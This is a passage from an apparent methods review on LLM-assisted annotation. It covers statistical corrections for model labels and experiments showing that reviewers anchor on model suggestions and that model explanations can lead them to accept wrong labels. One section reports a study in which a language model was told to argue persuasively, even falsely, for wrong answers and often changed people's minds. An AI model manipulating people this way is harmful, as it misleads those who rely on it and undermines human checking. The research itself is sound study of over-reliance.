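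Gligorić and colleagues used GPT-4o's stated confidence to set each text's probability of being sampled for human labeling, and updated these probabilities as human labels came in. They estimated five quantities from texts about politeness, global warming and political bias. Their estimates with 500 human labels were as precise as estimates that used 30% to 319% more human labels and no model. Uniform sampling with full weight on the model did worse on all five, and on the two politeness questions it did worse on average than ignoring the model. The two methods differ in both sampling and weight, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking uncertain items.

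The study also shows that uncorrected labels can reverse a finding. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was highest for headlines about global warming, at 0.57. Even there, its labels showed that headlines with words such as "proven" and "expert" were more likely to express agreement that global warming is a serious concern, while the human labels showed the opposite. In 100 trials, none of the confidence intervals from GPT-4o's labels alone contained the right answer.

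### When the experts' labels are wrong

Every method in this section treats the expert labels as correct. The guarantees therefore apply to what the experts would have said, including any errors caused by mistakes in the codebook. *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (2026) adds that a text may not contain the information that a definition requires, in which case no expert can label it correctly.

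Ordinary human error also causes problems that majority votes don't solve. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) simulated datasets of 50,000 items in which two people labelled a random 10%. They then estimated how strongly a label depended on another variable, where the correct answer was 1. Methods that took the model's or the human labels at face value gave estimates that were 0.41 to 0.85 too low, even when they combined the two people's labels. Both people tended to make mistakes on the same hard items, so combining their labels did not cancel the errors.

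In the same simulations, when the researchers used the combined labels to correct the overall rate, the result was off by less than one percentage point because the people's false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled. The 95% intervals were still too narrow, containing the true rate only 43% to 82% of the time. A correction that looks adequate for a single percentage may therefore fail badly when researchers compare groups or look for causes.

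Chew and Williams propose having an adjudicator relabel a random part of the human-labelled sample. Adjudicators can concentrate on disagreements, but they must also check some items on which the two people agreed, and the researchers must record each item's chance of selection. The method works only if the adjudicators are right, but it produced estimates with almost no bias and intervals that contained the right answer about 95% of the time.

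### When the experts have seen the model's label

An expert who defers to the model repeats its mistakes, which is the worst kind of error for these methods because it hides what they are trying to measure. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that crowd workers move towards a model's suggestions, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the same among reviewers in pathology. The two worked examples show how much this could matter. Suppose the experts adopt the model's label on half the items and would otherwise always be right.

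In the prediction-powered example, independent experts disagreed with the model on 50 of the 500 sampled items. At a deference rate of 50%, experts accept the model's label on 20 of the 40 false positives and 5 of the 10 missed positives, so they mark 130 + 20 − 5 = 145 items positive. The correction shrinks from 6 points to 3, and the estimate rises from 24% to 27%. A deference rate of 100% would eliminate the correction.

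The confidence interval also narrows, from ±2.9 points to ±2.1, because there seem to be fewer disagreements. It now runs from about 25% to 29%, which excludes the 24% that independent experts would have produced. A reader would see a more precise result and a model that agreed with experts on 95% of items instead of 90%.

In the PAC example, the deferring experts notice only 30 of the 60 errors in the pilot:

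| | Independent experts | Deferring experts |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound at a score of 0.4 | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Threshold for expert review | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Expert labels needed | 4,300 | 2,400 |
| Wrong labels left in the dataset | About 190 (1.9%) | About 830 (8.3%) |

The researchers would report that they saved 76% of the expert labels and that at most 5% of the labels are wrong, when over 8% are. Some of the extra errors come from setting the threshold too high. Others remain because the experts also accept half of the model's mistakes on the items they review above the threshold.

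Blind review of the pilot alone corrects only the threshold. If the experts label the pilot blind but then see the model's labels for the other 3,800 items, about 665 wrong labels remain, which still violates the 5% guarantee. PAC labelling therefore needs independent judgement on every item that experts label. Prediction-powered inference needs it only for the sample, so 500 blind labels would be enough in this example.

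If even that is too expensive, researchers could adapt the design of Chew and Williams by having experts review the whole sample with the model's labels visible and other experts label a random part of it blind. The blind labels would show how much seeing the model's labels changed the reviewers' answers, and the researchers could correct the estimate accordingly.

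## Does seeing the model's label change the reviewer's answer?

Reviewers who see a model's label tend to shift their answers towards it, sometimes by a large amount. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. It is harder to establish whether the answers get worse, because a suggestion can also remind someone of a correct label they had overlooked. In the experiments in this section, people saw labels without written reasons. Such reasons could make a suggestion more persuasive.

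### An experiment with 410 annotators

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* describes an experiment whose hypotheses the researchers preregistered. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara collected over 7,000 annotations from 410 crowd workers. Their main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. Five workers labelled each quote, choosing any number of the codebook's 20 labels or none, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

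A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, each in a different form:

- a line of text headed "Suggested tags"
- the same line with a note that the tags came from AI
- answers already highlighted on the form.

A suggested label could be plausible but wrong. In one published example, a speaker praises a local organisation and says, "You come, you get jobs". The suggested label was "Employers", but the codebook reserves that label for quotes that mention a workplace as a factor in a health decision, and the speaker doesn't mention a health decision.

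The table gives the share of GPT-4's suggested labels that the workers also chose. The ranges cover the three forms of suggestion.

| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the group with highlighted answers. The note about AI made little difference, which fits an earlier medical experiment by Gaube and colleagues. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that people wrote all the advice in that experiment, but some of it carried an AI label. Inaccurate advice made the readers less accurate whether or not it carried that label.

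Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against the workers' labels, as a developer might when validating a model. They used the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.30 has an F1 of 0.45, although the average of the two is 0.60.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole increase came from changes in people's answers. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose similarly, from 0.44 to 0.79, when workers had seen its suggestions. A study could report either figure as the model's performance against human labels, and readers would reach very different conclusions about whether to use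 the model.

The increase varied by label. For "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 without suggestions to 0.76 with them. For discussion of life after the pandemic, it was 0.81 in both cases, probably because the workers and GPT-4 already understood that label in much the same way.

The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher concluded about the conversations. The control group found 4 quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, making this the rarest of the three personal motivations in the codebook. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found 19, which made this motivation as common as the wish to get back to normal.

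Workers took longer with GPT-4's suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds without them. The groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain the difference. These workers felt more confident in their answers and failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group. They still seem to have read the quotes, so comprehension checks won't necessarily detect anchoring.

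### How deference raises agreement

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows how agreement can rise while accuracy falls. Let *d* be the deference rate, the share of items on which a reviewer adopts the model's label instead of judging independently. Let *A* be the agreement between the model and the same reviewer in a blind review. The reviewer always agrees with the model when deferring and agrees at the rate *A* otherwise:

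open agreement = d + (1 − d)A

Suppose the labels are yes or no, the model is right on 80% of items, an independent reviewer is right on 90%, and their errors are unrelated. Then their agreement is A = 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.74. If the reviewer defers to the model on a random half of the items, agreement rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.74 = 0.87, but the accuracy of the reviewed labels falls from 0.90 to 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.85.

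Blind agreement understates the model's true accuracy of 0.80 because the reviewer's own mistakes count against the model, and open agreement overstates it because the reviewer repeats some of the model's mistakes. With a deference rate of 1, open agreement would be perfect however inaccurate the model was.

Reviewers who see the same suggestion can also agree more with one another, because they defer to the same label. In this example, two independent reviewers agree on 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82% of items. How much this changes depends on whether they defer on the same items:

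| | Blind review | Open review, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each reviewer's labels | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Agreement between reviewers who defer on the same items | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Agreement between reviewers who defer independently | 0.82 | 0.825 |

In the last row, both reviewers defer on a quarter of the items and always agree on those. On half of the items only one defers, and they agree 74% of the time. On the remaining quarter neither defers, and they agree 82% of the time. Overall agreement is 0.25 + 0.37 + 0.205 = 0.825, barely higher than in a blind review.

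Real reviewers probably fall between the last two rows, because they are likely to defer on many of the same difficult items. Agreement also has more room to rise on subjective tasks. If each reviewer were right only 70% of the time and independently deferred to the model on half the items, their agreement would rise from 0.58 to about 0.71.

Agreement between reviewers is therefore a poor test of whether the model's label anchored them. It can rise because reviewers make the same mistakes, or barely change while their agreement with the model rises by 13 points.

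### Tests with experts

Choi, Akter and colleagues found a similar effect among specialists. For *The LLM Effect* (2024), four policy experts assigned 20 topics to the paragraphs of interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one transcript unaided and a different one with GPT-4's labels visible, and each transcript was labelled once under each condition.

The average kappa between the experts and GPT-4 was 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It was higher with suggestions for all four experts, but the increase ranged from 0.03 to 0.55. The expert with the largest increase had been interrupted repeatedly while working, which may have contributed. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but they treat 176 paragraphs as separate observations when only four people took part. The evidence that suggestions increase agreement is convincing, but the size of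 the increase is very uncertain.

The formula gives a rough deference rate for these experts. They chose 44% of GPT-4's labels when working unaided and 71% when they could see them. Rearranging the formula gives:

d = (open agreement − A) / (1 − A) = (0.71 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) ≈ 0.5

If deference explains the whole increase, the experts deferred on about half of the suggestions. They also worked faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding the expert who was interrupted. The crowd workers in the New York experiment didn't work any faster, so anchoring doesn't depend on saving time.

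A larger medical study suggests otherwise. In *Digital Registrar*, Chow, Chang and colleagues (2026) had two pathologists correct a model's draft summaries of 893 pathology reports and label 196 of the same reports without the drafts. The pathologists' agreement with each other, measured by kappa, differed by an average of only 0.015 between the two conditions, with a median difference of zero. Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts did not systematically anchor the pathologists.

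The evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerns the pathologists' agreement with each other. The last row of the table shows that this agreement can stay almost the same even if both reviewers defer to the model on half the items. A better test would compare each pathologist's labels with the model's draft, both when the pathologist had seen the draft and when they hadn't. The pathologists may still have deferred less than the policy experts, since finding a tumour's stage in a report leaves less room for interpretation than choosing topics for an interview. Both also co-wrote the study, so they may have been more careful than reviewers doing routine work.

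### Annotators who reject many suggestions

Earlier experiments had more favourable results. In *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021) had 21 students label tweets as supporting, opposing or commenting neutrally on public health measures, or as unrelated to them. One group worked unaided, and two received suggestions from a small language model. These two groups accepted about 70% of the suggestions, and the rate did not increase over time. The researchers concluded that the students continued to think critically.

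The students with suggestions also did better on 60 test tweets that experts had labelled. Their two groups had accuracies of 0.91 and 0.83, compared with 0.71 for the unaided group, and agreement among them was also higher. But the test tweets came from the set that the researchers had used to develop the model, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 94–97% of them. A student who accepted every suggestion would have scored higher than any group's average, so the test can't show whether the students reviewed the suggestions carefully or deferred to them.

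Reviewers can also reject 30% of the suggestions and still defer to the model often. The model was right on 68% of the expert-labelled tweets held back from its training, and the unaided students were right on 71% of the test tweets. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the four labels, students working blind would have chosen the model's label about 51% of the time. An acceptance rate of 70% then implies a deference rate of about 0.4. This estimate is rough, but it shows why an acceptance rate means little without a blind comparison.

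The same article cites three earlier studies that found no measurable bias among expert annotators, but these findings may be less reassuring than they seem. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues warn that judging quality by agreement between annotators can overestimate it when the annotators have all seen the same suggestions. They name work by one of the three teams as an example of research that uses this measure.

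Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) provide the strongest evidence that suggestions can help, in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. They had 54 crowd workers sort questions from a phone company's customers into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints". Experts had already labelled the questions. Some workers saw the full list of categories in alphabetical order. Others first saw the five categories a model ranked most likely, with the model's confidence in each, and could open the full list.

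Workers were right 72% of the time without a model, 79% with a weak model and 78% with a stronger one. Only the improvement with the weak model was statistically significant. The weak model's top suggestion was right 44% of the time and the stronger model's 59%, so the workers were not accepting every top suggestion. A short list that usually contained the right answer seems to have helped them even when the top suggestion was wrong.

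The workers were less critical of the stronger model, however. When its top suggestion was wrong, they chose it 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the weak model. Combining these rates with the models' error rates gives the share of all answers on which workers accepted a wrong top suggestion:

- weak model: 0.56 × 0.11 ≈ 6%
- stronger model: 0.41 × 0.26 ≈ 11%.

The stronger model made fewer mistakes, but the workers missed more of them. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weak model's confident errors made the workers suspicious. The stronger model's errors may also have been harder to recognise, and the workers might have made some of the same mistakes without its help.

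Reviewers' knowledge of the codebook also affects which errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 crowd workers checked greenhouse gas figures supposedly extracted by AI from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those that took a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the definitions to spot.

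A wrong label that misapplies the codebook, like 7.3 in the Air Canada case, is closer to the last kind. But every worker saw suggestions, so this experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made unaided. In one difficult table the suggested figure was correct, but only 21% of workers judged it correctly, so the errors there came from a lack of knowledge rather than deference.

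Some workers also had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures overall, including fewer correct ones. Workers with a favourable attitude to AI missed more errors than sceptical workers did. A deference rate measured in one project may therefore not apply to another with different reviewers or a different form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise concludes that over-reliance on automated systems appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions.

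### Could the suggestions be correcting omissions?

People labelling without help can overlook labels, especially when an item can have several. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) compares old human labels with revised ones for short sentences used by the language-learning company Duolingo. The labels describe the speaker. For example, "My wife is smart" implies that the speaker is an adult, which an annotator could easily fail to record.

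Gao and colleagues found that models could help identify cases that annotators had overlooked. But not every revised label corrects an omission, because the researchers had also clarified the definitions in the meantime. For the labels "male" and "female", the kappa between old and revised labels was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. The researchers attribute this to differences in how annotators infer a speaker's gender. They deliberately chose many sentences on which a model and the old labels disagreed, so labels probably changed more often in this sample than they would in the whole collection.

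Workers in the New York experiment may also have missed many labels. They had to consider 20 labels for every quote, and perhaps the control group overlooked most of the 19 quotes about data. In that case, the labels produced with suggestions would be better, and GPT-4's true F1 would be closer to 0.79 than to 0.47.

The experiment rules out the possibility that workers would have chosen GPT-4's labels anyway, because the control group chose only 40% of them. It can't show whether the additional labels were right, because the only reference labels came from the crowd workers themselves. Llama's results don't settle this either. Workers moved towards whichever model's suggestions they saw, but both sets of suggestions could have reminded them of correct labels.

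Experts could settle the question by judging the additional labels without knowing which group chose them. For the label about decisions based on data, they would need to read only about 20 quotes. Community workers who wrote the codebook also labelled quotes from the conversations, and those labels could serve as a reference if they cover the same quotes.

The study of policy experts offers better evidence that reminders are not the whole explanation. If the suggestions only reminded the experts of missing topics, the experts should still have added about as many topics of their own as they did when working unaided. The published precision and recall imply that, for every 100 labels GPT-4 suggested, the experts chose about 31 that it had not suggested when they worked unaided, but only 19 when they could see the suggestions. The number fell on all four transcripts. Seeing the model's labels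 apparently made the experts overlook, or decide against, topics they would otherwise have included.

An earlier stage of the same study also suggests that seeing the model's output influences reviewers. Two experts who drew up a list of topics unaided ended with 27, while two who started from GPT-4's list of 22 ended with 12, most of them from that list. The two pairs read different transcripts, which may explain part of the difference. The final list agreed by all four experts included five topics that GPT-4 had missed, such as policing and surveillance.

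Reminders also can't explain why people adopt wrong suggestions. In their mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues planted wrong ratings in 12 of the 40 cases, and these misled even very experienced radiologists. A suggestion can therefore correct one reviewer's omission and cause another's mistake, and both count as successes for the model in the agreement rate.

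## Do the model's explanations persuade reviewers to accept wrong labels?

They can. People already move towards a model's label when it comes without a reason, and an argument for a wrong label can move them further. But in some experiments, arguments helped reviewers spot mistakes. The outcome seems to depend on how easily the reviewer can check the argument.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

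Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) studied fact-checking in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where each label is either "accurate" or "inaccurate". They took 1,918 sentences that the chatbot Gemini had written in reply to real users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and their majority vote became the reference label.

The researchers then trained a version of Gemini to check the sentences. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, wrote its reasoning about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran the model 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the most common verdict as its label. They measured its confidence with a consistency score, the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

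The model was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Crowd workers, who could also search the web, were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote (an appendix gives 84.7% for the majority). But on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Using the workers' labels for those 280 sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

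The gain is about 30 sentences (280 × (0.713 − 0.605) ≈ 30). Jain and colleagues picked the cut-off of 0.62 because it was among the best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on a new collection. Confident errors also limit this kind of routing. The model mislabelled about 236 sentences, but only 111 of them were among the 280 that people checked, so even perfect reviewers would have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%.

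### Ten versions of the same task

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the model could help people with the sentences it was weak on. They split crowd workers into ten groups averaging 72 people. One group worked without help. Eight saw some part of the model's output, such as its search results, the quotations it had selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence. The last group saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, a format the researchers call debate. Everyone who got help also got several warnings that it could be misleading.

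Overall accuracy can hide over-reliance, because gains on sentences the model gets right may cancel losses on those it gets wrong. The researchers therefore looked separately at the sentences where the model's verdict was wrong. They counted a group as over-reliant if it was significantly less accurate on these sentences than the unaided group. The comparison is essential because these sentences were also harder for people.

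| What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Accuracy on all 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Search results, evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

These figures are for individual answers, not majority votes. The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row, given that the model was right on 60.5% of the sentences.

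Reasoning and verdicts together raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. The net effect was too small to be statistically significant, but agreement with the model changed a lot. With only two labels, a person who gets a sentence wrong when the model is also wrong has agreed with the model. People who saw the reasoning and verdicts therefore agreed with it on about 74% of the sentences:

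0.605 × 0.86 + 0.395 × 0.55 ≈ 0.74

The same calculation gives 58% for the unaided group. A validation study that showed reviewers the model's reasoning and verdicts would have reported 74% agreement with a model that was right 60.5% of the time.

People who saw only the verdict were less affected. When the model was wrong, this group did somewhat worse than the unaided group, but the estimated effect was less than half as large and not significant. The same was true of people who saw the evidence and reasoning without a verdict. But adding the model's confidence to the verdict alone produced significant over-reliance, even though the confidence was low for all of these sentences.

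In a follow-up, workers could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Even with this incentive, those who saw the model's reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided workers when the model was wrong.

### Why the evidence alone did no harm

People shown evidence without a verdict have to draw their own conclusion. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so the model could choose poor ones but could not invent them. It could also find a good source and misread it, in which case the quotation would support the correct label even though the model's reasoning supported the wrong one. Jain and colleagues classified the help by the model's final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence, so they can't say how often this happened.

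The benefit of showing evidence is less well supported than the harm of showing reasoning with a verdict. The improvement from evidence had a p-value of 0.023, but the study compared nine kinds of help with the unaided group, and a standard correction for that many comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.006. The harm from reasoning with verdicts meets that threshold, with a p-value below 0.001.

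Search results alone and the debate format neither helped nor hurt significantly. People may have ignored them. The debate format was twice as long as the next longest version, and the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides.

The best format also depends on how often the model is right about the items under review. In the table, when the model was right, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts did about 7 points better than those who saw only evidence. When it was wrong, they did about 19 points worse. If these differences held elsewhere, showing the reasoning and verdicts would produce more accurate labels only if the model were right on about three-quarters of the items or more. The model will often be less accurate than that on a queue of doubtful labels. It may be accurate enough on a random audit sample, but reviewers of that sample should work blind anyway.

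### How practice changed the result

To get enough answers for a majority vote, Jain and colleagues repeated the evidence condition with 264 people, some of whom had done the task before. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combining these labels with the model's labels for the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, the best result in the study.

Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably came from practice. In a later round, unaided workers were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% at the start. When the doubtful sentences went to these more practised workers, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so the evidence no longer made a real difference.

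The fullest explanations now made people less accurate. Workers who saw the evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence were right on 70.0% of the doubtful sentences, compared with 74.1% for unaided workers. As people improved, they gained less from the model's correct answers and lost more from its wrong ones. The same may be true of experts who know a codebook well.

### Explanations that helped people find errors

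In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) got a very different result using logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test. Eighty science and engineering students each answered ten multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT-5's answer on the screen. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four.

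| What students saw besides the model's answer | Chose the model's answer when it was right | Found the correct answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations helped students whether the model was right or wrong. Only students who saw the explanations did better than the model, which scored 60%.

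One likely reason is that the model was prompted to write one or two sentences about every option and how it related to the question. Students could therefore compare the case for the model's answer with what it had written about the correct one. A typical label justification supports only the label the model chose.

The result for wrong answers rests on little data. Each group had 20 students and the model got only four questions wrong, so the comparison is between 38 of 80 answers and 22 of 80. If the explanation for one question gave away the correct option, that could account for most of the difference. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for these recoveries as for overall accuracy, which is probably a copying error.

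No group answered the LSAT questions without the model, so the experiment can't measure over-reliance the way the fact-checking study did. Some students might have answered correctly if they had never seen the model's wrong answer. When the model was wrong, students failed to find the correct answer more than half the time, even with its explanations.

The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel of a pattern. When the model was wrong, students who saw its written explanations answered correctly 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

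In a smaller experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the model's answer, and after seeing an explanation in words or as a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their average confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

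### What distinguishes the tasks?

The fact-checking and LSAT results may differ because the model's reasoning was easier to check on the LSAT questions. The model's accuracy can't explain the difference, because it was about 60% in both. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a student can compare each step of an explanation with the text. A fact-checker who wants to check a summary of web sources has to open the sources and perhaps look for others. Students working on the visual puzzles had to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes and positions.

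Participants also differed in how much they could learn from the model. Unaided fact-checkers did better than the model on the doubtful sentences, so following it was often a mistake. The students scored only 48.5% when they saw the model's answer alone, which left more room for an explanation to help. This account is only plausible, because the experiments differ in other ways, including the models and the number of options.

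Label review can resemble either task. In the Air Canada case, a reviewer who has the tie-breaking rule can reject even a good argument for the wrong label (7.3), but to a reviewer without the rule, the argument looks complete. If the model also had to explain why it rejected the closest alternative, the reviewer would at least know that the correct label (3.1) was possible. The LSAT result makes this worth trying, but only an experiment on labels could show whether it works.

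### Advisers who are always wrong

The comparison between tasks doesn't show how much of the persuasion comes from the argument and how much from the answer itself. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. In one of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 two-option reasoning questions and rated their confidence. They then got a language model's advice on five of them and could change their answers.

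For the fifth question, the researchers chose one that the student had answered correctly with very high confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students talked with it for up to five minutes, while others saw only a one-line message presenting the wrong answer as correct. Of the students who talked with the adviser, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message.

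The researchers assigned students to the two formats at random, so this is strong evidence that arguments can persuade people much more than a bare answer does. An ordinary label justification probably has a smaller effect, because the researchers told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, and it could respond to a student's objections. A labelling model usually writes one short reason and hasn't been told to mislead.

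The conversations also helped students recognise good advice. The table shows how often the adviser changed a student's mind on the first four questions, when the researchers didn't reveal the correct answers:

| Form of advice | Adviser was right | Adviser was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-line message | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The arguments made correct advice much more persuasive and wrong advice somewhat more persuasive. This helps reconcile the LSAT and fact-checking results, because explanations can improve people's answers on average and still lead them to accept more of the model's errors, which a validation study is meant to count.

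Students learned to distrust a bad adviser only if they were told the correct answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on the first four questions still persuaded 48% of students in conversation on the fifth. One that had been right on all four persuaded 38%, and the difference was not significant. With feedback after every question, the adviser that had been wrong persuaded 21% and the one that had been right persuaded 67%. Reviewers of labels usually get no feedback, because their job is to establish the correct label.

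In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared a language model with human advisers. When arguing for a wrong answer on the final question, the model succeeded 63% of the time and the human advisers 33%. When arguing for a correct answer, the model succeeded 78% of the time and the advisers 65%. The model's messages were about four times as long, which may have made its arguments look better supported. Reviewers who are good at judging a colleague's reasoning may therefore find a model's arguments harder to resist.

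### Two reviews of disputed labels

In two labelling projects, people settled disputes between a model and earlier human labels, with very different results. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) labelled pairs of concepts by whether one is essential to the other. For instance, verbal communication is essential to mentoring, but written communication is not. Four annotators labelled the pairs independently, then discussed their disagreements.

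The model's labels matched the resulting reference labels on 308 of 324 test pairs. Annotators from the original discussions then reviewed the other 16 pairs. They could see the model's reasoning, and they accepted its label every time. They took about one minute per pair, compared with about four in the original discussions. Itoku and colleagues conclude that the human labels for these 16 pairs were wrong.

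In *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, three psychology experts judged 101 disputed cases. For each case they saw the model's label and the earlier human one, without being told which was which or given reasons for either. Each expert chose the model's labels and the human ones about equally often. One expert rejected both labels in 45% of cases, while the other two did so in 5% and 9%. Agreement among the three was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two people) of 0.20.

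Luck can't plausibly explain the Amazon result. If the annotators had chosen between the two labels at random, they would have sided with the model all 16 times about once in 65,000 attempts. But the result doesn't show whether they agreed because the model was right or because its reasoning was persuasive. The shorter review time doesn't settle this either, since people are quick to accept both a good argument and one they haven't checked.

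The contrast with the psychology experts fits the idea that visible reasoning sways reviewers, but it can't prove it because the two reviews differed in so many other ways:

- **The rule.** The Amazon annotators had agreed that a concept was essential only if it was always necessary. A model that applied this rule consistently could well have caught their lapses. The psychology texts often described events without stating the writer's thoughts, so there may have been no clearly correct label to find.
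- **The reviewers.** The Amazon annotators were reconsidering labels they had helped to produce, and they knew which label was the model's. The psychology experts were judging labels from two unnamed sources.
- **The choices.** The psychology experts could accept both labels, reject both or agree with one in part. At Amazon there were only two possible labels, so anyone who gave up the original had to accept the model's.

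Seven of the 16 Amazon disputes were also close enough that a modest argument could decide them. In these, the model had rated the concept "usually necessary", one step below the "always" that would have made it essential.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the model's reasoning for a random half of the disputed items and only the two labels for the rest. They could also have the model argue in equal detail for the original human label. If annotators tended to accept whichever label came with reasoning, the reasoning would be persuading them whether or not it was right. Sixteen items are too few for such a test. Even if annotators sided with the model on 8 of 8 items with reasoning and 4 of 8 without, the difference would not be statistically significant (p = 0.08).

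### Trials with clinicians

Medical trials test whether professional knowledge protects people from wrong explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital clinicians to judge whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reported that 226 clinicians saw an AI system's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were images highlighting what the system had relied on.

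Predictions from an ordinary model with explanations raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, while predictions from deliberately biased models greatly reduced it. The explanations should have revealed the bias because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. However, clinicians who saw these explanations did not recover the lost accuracy.

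This trial shows that clinicians can fail to act on an explanation that reveals a mistake. It doesn't show that a persuasive argument misled them, because a highlighted image makes no argument. Such images may also add little when the model is helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI system's predictions. Adding highlighted images raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

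Written reasoning did better in a trial with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave each radiologist 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked unaided, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

| What radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over unaided radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
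|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short justification | 2.5 points | 65% (top diagnosis) | 63–80% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 80% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Compared with a bare answer, the reasoning didn't make radiologists noticeably more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, but the ranked list apparently did. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities can look complete and discourage physicians from considering others.

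The formats are hard to compare, however, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each. The accuracies in the table amount to five, seven and four wrong diagnoses out of 20. A statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of the output still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison excluded the cases in which the model's help mattered most, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was useless.

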